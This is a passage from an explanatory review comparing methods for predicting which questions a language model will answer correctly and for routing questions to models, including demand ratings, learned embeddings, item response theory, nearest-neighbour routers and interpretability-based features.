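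GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models, but its ratings don't appear to have predicted its own results unusually well. On new benchmarks, the ratings beat the fine-tuned model by 0.09 for GPT-4o and by 0.11 for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Learning descriptions of models

Research on learned representations has focused on describing models, partly for routing (sending each question to the model most likely to answer it well). *EmbedLLM* (2024), an early example, learned a list of numbers for each of 112 models from their answers to 36,054 questions.

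In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe models by how they use the words in a question rather than by whether they answer correctly. They gave 239 open models the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions. For each answer option, they calculated how strongly each word in the question affected the probability the model gave that option. This produced around 100,000 numbers per model, which they compressed into a shorter list by random projection, a method that approximately preserves the distances between models.

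Models from the same family were usually close together, and so were some models with similar specialties. For example, Llemma 34B and DeepSeek-Math 7B were neighbours; they come from different developers, but both are trained for mathematics.

On EmbedLLM's routing data, ABLE chose a model that answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for EmbedLLM's own representations. Sending every question to the single best model gave 60.5%, so using either method instead of one model mattered much more than the choice between them. ABLE's 1.1-point lead is large compared with the variation across five random seeds, which was at most 0.3 points for either method, but that variation doesn't include the effect of which test questions were chosen.

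### Learning descriptions of new questions

ABLE describes models, but routing also requires information about the new question. Shang and colleagues first used matrix factorisation to learn a list of numbers for each question that models had already answered, then trained a neural network to predict that list from the question's text embedding. For a new question, the network predicts the list, and the usual formula gives each model's chance of success.

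They tested this on 11 scenarios from HELM, such as mathematics problems and questions about facts in Wikipedia, and measured AUROC both for ranking the models on a single question and for ranking the questions for a single model. The method did well at both on new questions from scenarios it had been trained on. When it was trained on one scenario and tested on another, it could still often rank the models, but its rankings of the questions were much closer to chance.

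Ranking models carries over to a new scenario more easily than ranking questions for one model. A model that does well in one scenario will probably do well in another, so the predictor can rank models without using any information about the question. To rank questions for one model, it has to distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile of AUROC instead of the average, which makes the results look better. If the 90th percentile for ranking questions is close to 0.5, then about nine out of ten models scored no higher than that. For ranking models, chance alone can raise the 90th percentile. If 30 models get a question right and 30 get it wrong, pure guessing would give a 90th percentile of about 0.60.

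The method's extra structure didn't always help. The method consistently ranked models better than a single-difficulty version of item response theory did, but it beat a simpler regression on the text embedding, which used no shared list of abilities, only in some scenarios.

### Fixing which abilities an item needs

A tester can also combine the two approaches by fixing the meaning of each number in advance and learning its value from data. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *Beyond Scores*. They defined 35 abilities, including areas such as algebra and processes such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model then filled in a table for each question, with a 1 for each ability it requires and a 0 for the rest. Experts reviewed the full list of abilities and spot-checked a tenth of the table.

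The zeros limit how the axes can be rotated. If a question needs algebra but not geometry, only the algebra number may affect the prediction, and a rotation that mixed the two would usually break this rule. The labels therefore give the numbers a meaning, if the labels are right.

The researchers estimated the 35 abilities of 41 models from their answers, using a neural network in which a higher ability never lowers the predicted chance of success. For a new question, they gave the network only the labels and set difficulty and discrimination to standard values. The average AUROC was above 0.81 for held-out questions from the same benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 for questions from another benchmark. Versions for physics, chemistry and computer science scored between 0.77 and 0.79.

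These figures are hard to judge because the comparison methods were weak. One predicted every answer from the model's average accuracy. Another used a single ability score for the model and assumed the same standard difficulty for every new question. Both gave all new questions the same chance of being answered correctly, so their AUROC had to be 0.5. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their labels with text embeddings or with a rough rating of each question's difficulty. All three benchmarks also tested mathematics, so predicting one from another was easier than predicting a new benchmark in the General Scales study.

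Some evidence suggests that the individual abilities are stable. Nineteen of the 35 had more than ten questions in every benchmark, and for 14 of these, estimates from any two benchmarks had a rank correlation above 0.5 across models. But general ability could produce the same result, because a strong model would score high on every ability in every benchmark. A better check would be whether algebra estimates from one benchmark correlate more closely with algebra estimates from another than with geometry estimates.

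Writing a good list of abilities takes expert work, and a language model might be able to do part of it. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had a model compare pairs of texts and explain how they differed. A language model then grouped the explanations into named features, and a statistical method scored each text on them. The full procedure recovered all the features that the researchers had planted in 200 artificial cover letters. It might also find demands missing from a rubric, but Arnaudo and colleagues tested it on cover letters and online debates, not on questions for AI models.

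### Predicting from a few answers

Learned representations can also reduce the number of questions a new model has to answer. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) presents WILD, a collection of 65 models' answers to 109,564 items, and uses it to study how few answers are needed to predict a model's results on tasks it has not attempted.

Such predictions depend on earlier models. Suppose 60 models have answered every item, and a new model answers 20 of the items. If its successes and failures on those 20 resemble those of a few earlier models, its results on the remaining items will probably resemble theirs too. A more varied set of earlier models is more likely to include good matches.

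*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) found that predictions of a model's benchmark score from a few questions get much worse when the model is stronger than those used in fitting. If every earlier model failed the same two questions, their answers can't show that a stronger model will solve one and fail the other. For stronger models, the existing methods in the comparison did not consistently beat a plain average over randomly chosen questions.

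A plain average is less precise than a prediction from earlier models when some of them closely match the new model, but its error doesn't depend on finding such a match. With 100 random questions, the standard error is at most 5 points for any model. The average applies only to the benchmark the questions come from, so it can't predict a score on a different task. A tester can therefore use earlier models to shorten routine tests of ordinary models, but should give a new leading model more questions, chosen at random.

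The predictor in General Scales partly avoids this problem because it learns only from the model's own answers, so it doesn't need similar models. But it needs questions hard enough for the model to fail, and there were too few of those for o1.

### Simple methods and reworded questions

A simple method may be enough to extract any useful information in a text embedding. A nearest-neighbour method finds the questions whose embeddings are closest to that of a new question and averages each model's results on them. In *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, Li (2025) compared this method with more complex learned methods on ten text test sets. The scores, out of 100, measure how well a router balances answer quality against cost. Choosing models at random scored 40.4, and perfect choices would score 64.9.

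| Method | Average score | Points lost on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 53.1 | 3.3 |
| Linear matrix factorisation | 52.7 | 6.7 |
| Nearest neighbours (100 questions) | 52.7 | 2.6 |
| Graph neural network (100 questions) | 51.8 | 3.8 |
| Plain neural network | 51.7 | 4.2 |

Li emphasises that nearest neighbours matched or beat complex methods, but plain linear regression had the highest average. Using only 10 neighbours lowered the score to 49.2. All the methods in the table started from the same text embeddings and closed only about half of the gap between random and perfect choices, so the embeddings may limit performance more than the methods do.

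In a separate test, Li trained each router on one dataset and tried it on others. Matrix factorisation's score dropped the most, to 70.0, and nearest neighbours' dropped the least, to 73.9. Linear regression finished almost level with nearest neighbours, at 73.7. Learning a separate list of numbers for each model did not improve predictions on familiar questions in these tests, and it made them worse on unfamiliar ones.

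Nearest-neighbour routers have a different weakness, which is that they can be sensitive to wording. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, reworded questions without changing their meaning and checked whether the router still chose the same model. Nearest-neighbour routers were most accurate, but also least stable, when choosing among a group of specialist models. A router that prompts a language model stayed stable under every kind of change, including typing errors, full paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

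An embedding depends partly on a task's wording, so a small change in wording can give it different neighbours. Demand ratings should be more stable, because a rubric directs the rater's attention to the task itself. But Zhou and colleagues didn't report a test of this in their main results, and GPT-4o's ratings could also vary with the wording.

### Reading features from inside a model

Ratings and text embeddings describe a question before the model reads it. A tester with access to the model's activations can instead look for signs that the model is solving the question in the right way while it works.

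In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on five kinds of task. One is to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sound method would compare the price with each limit and then combine the two results.

The researchers find where the model stores such an intermediate result by copying activations from one run into another. If the answer changes as the copied result implies, those activations help cause the answer. For a new question, the researchers copy the activations at that location into runs on other questions that the model had answered correctly, and check how strongly the model then favours the answer it gave to the new question. If it favours that answer strongly, the model is probably using the method that worked before, and its answer is more likely to be right.

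Huang and colleagues found that, under familiar conditions, features with a causal role predicted correctness about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. They then changed details that should not matter, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs, or changed the inputs, for example by using names from another language. After these changes, the causal features clearly outperformed both the model's confidence and classifiers trained on other activations. The researchers report that their best method improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

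An ordinary classifier can rely on any pattern that accompanies right answers in its training data, and that pattern may disappear when conditions change. A feature that helps the model produce its answer is more likely to stay relevant. But finding one requires access to the model's activations and a correct account of how the model solves the task. Researchers have such accounts for small, well-defined tasks, but only partial ones for more open-ended tasks. Customers who can reach a model only through its developer's service can't use this method.

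### Choosing between the approaches

Only *General Scales* tested hand-chosen descriptions (demand ratings) and learned ones on the same models and questions. The two were equal on discrimination for familiar tasks, and the ratings did better on new ones. The AUROCs of about 0.8 in *Beyond Scores* can't be compared with these results because the models, questions and benchmarks were different. For a router that handles familiar kinds of questions, a text embedding and linear regression are a sensible start. For a new kind of task, demand ratings are better supported, though the evidence is weaker for models that reason at length.

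The evidence on interpretability is less complete. The human checks support the claim that people can understand and apply the scales. Zhou and colleagues also argue that a profile explains a failure by showing which ability was too low for the question, but their prediction tests don't establish this. Two pairs of scales correlated above 0.8, and six of the 19 ratings predicted success about as well as all of them, so several explanations could fit the same failure. An important part of the predictive power also comes from volume, atypicality and unguessability, which are not abilities. Researchers could settle the matter by rewriting questions to raise one demand while holding the others fixed, then checking whether the models that fail are those with low ability on that scale.

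The approaches also need different data. For demand ratings, a language model must rate every question once, and each new AI model must then answer a large set of questions, though Zhou and colleagues found that a much smaller set gave nearly the same ability profiles. Matrix factorisation needs answers from many models but no ratings. ABLE needs no answer key to describe a model, but its main form needs access to the model's internal calculations. A tester who can see only one model's answers can therefore use only a method that learns from that model alone, such as the predictor in General Scales.

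None of these studies tested what happens when a developer tries to manipulate the result, so claims about manipulation are based only on reasoning. A very short fixed test is probably the easiest to exploit, since a developer who learns its 20 items can train on them and distort every prediction based on the answers. Choosing different items for each model makes this harder. A public set of rated questions has the same weakness on a larger scale, because training on its level-5 questions would raise a model's measured ability. The atypicality rating only partly protects against this, because it estimates how likely a question is to be widely available, not whether a particular developer used it.

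Someone could also manipulate a router that relies on embeddings by wording a request to resemble questions on which a certain model did well. Huot and colleagues showed that innocent rewording can change a router's choice of model, which makes deliberate manipulation plausible. If the router used hand-chosen features instead, an attacker would have to mislead the rater about what the task demands. That may be harder, but language models that rate questions can be misled too. A tester could check for this by giving the rater deliberately misleading versions of questions whose ratings are already known.
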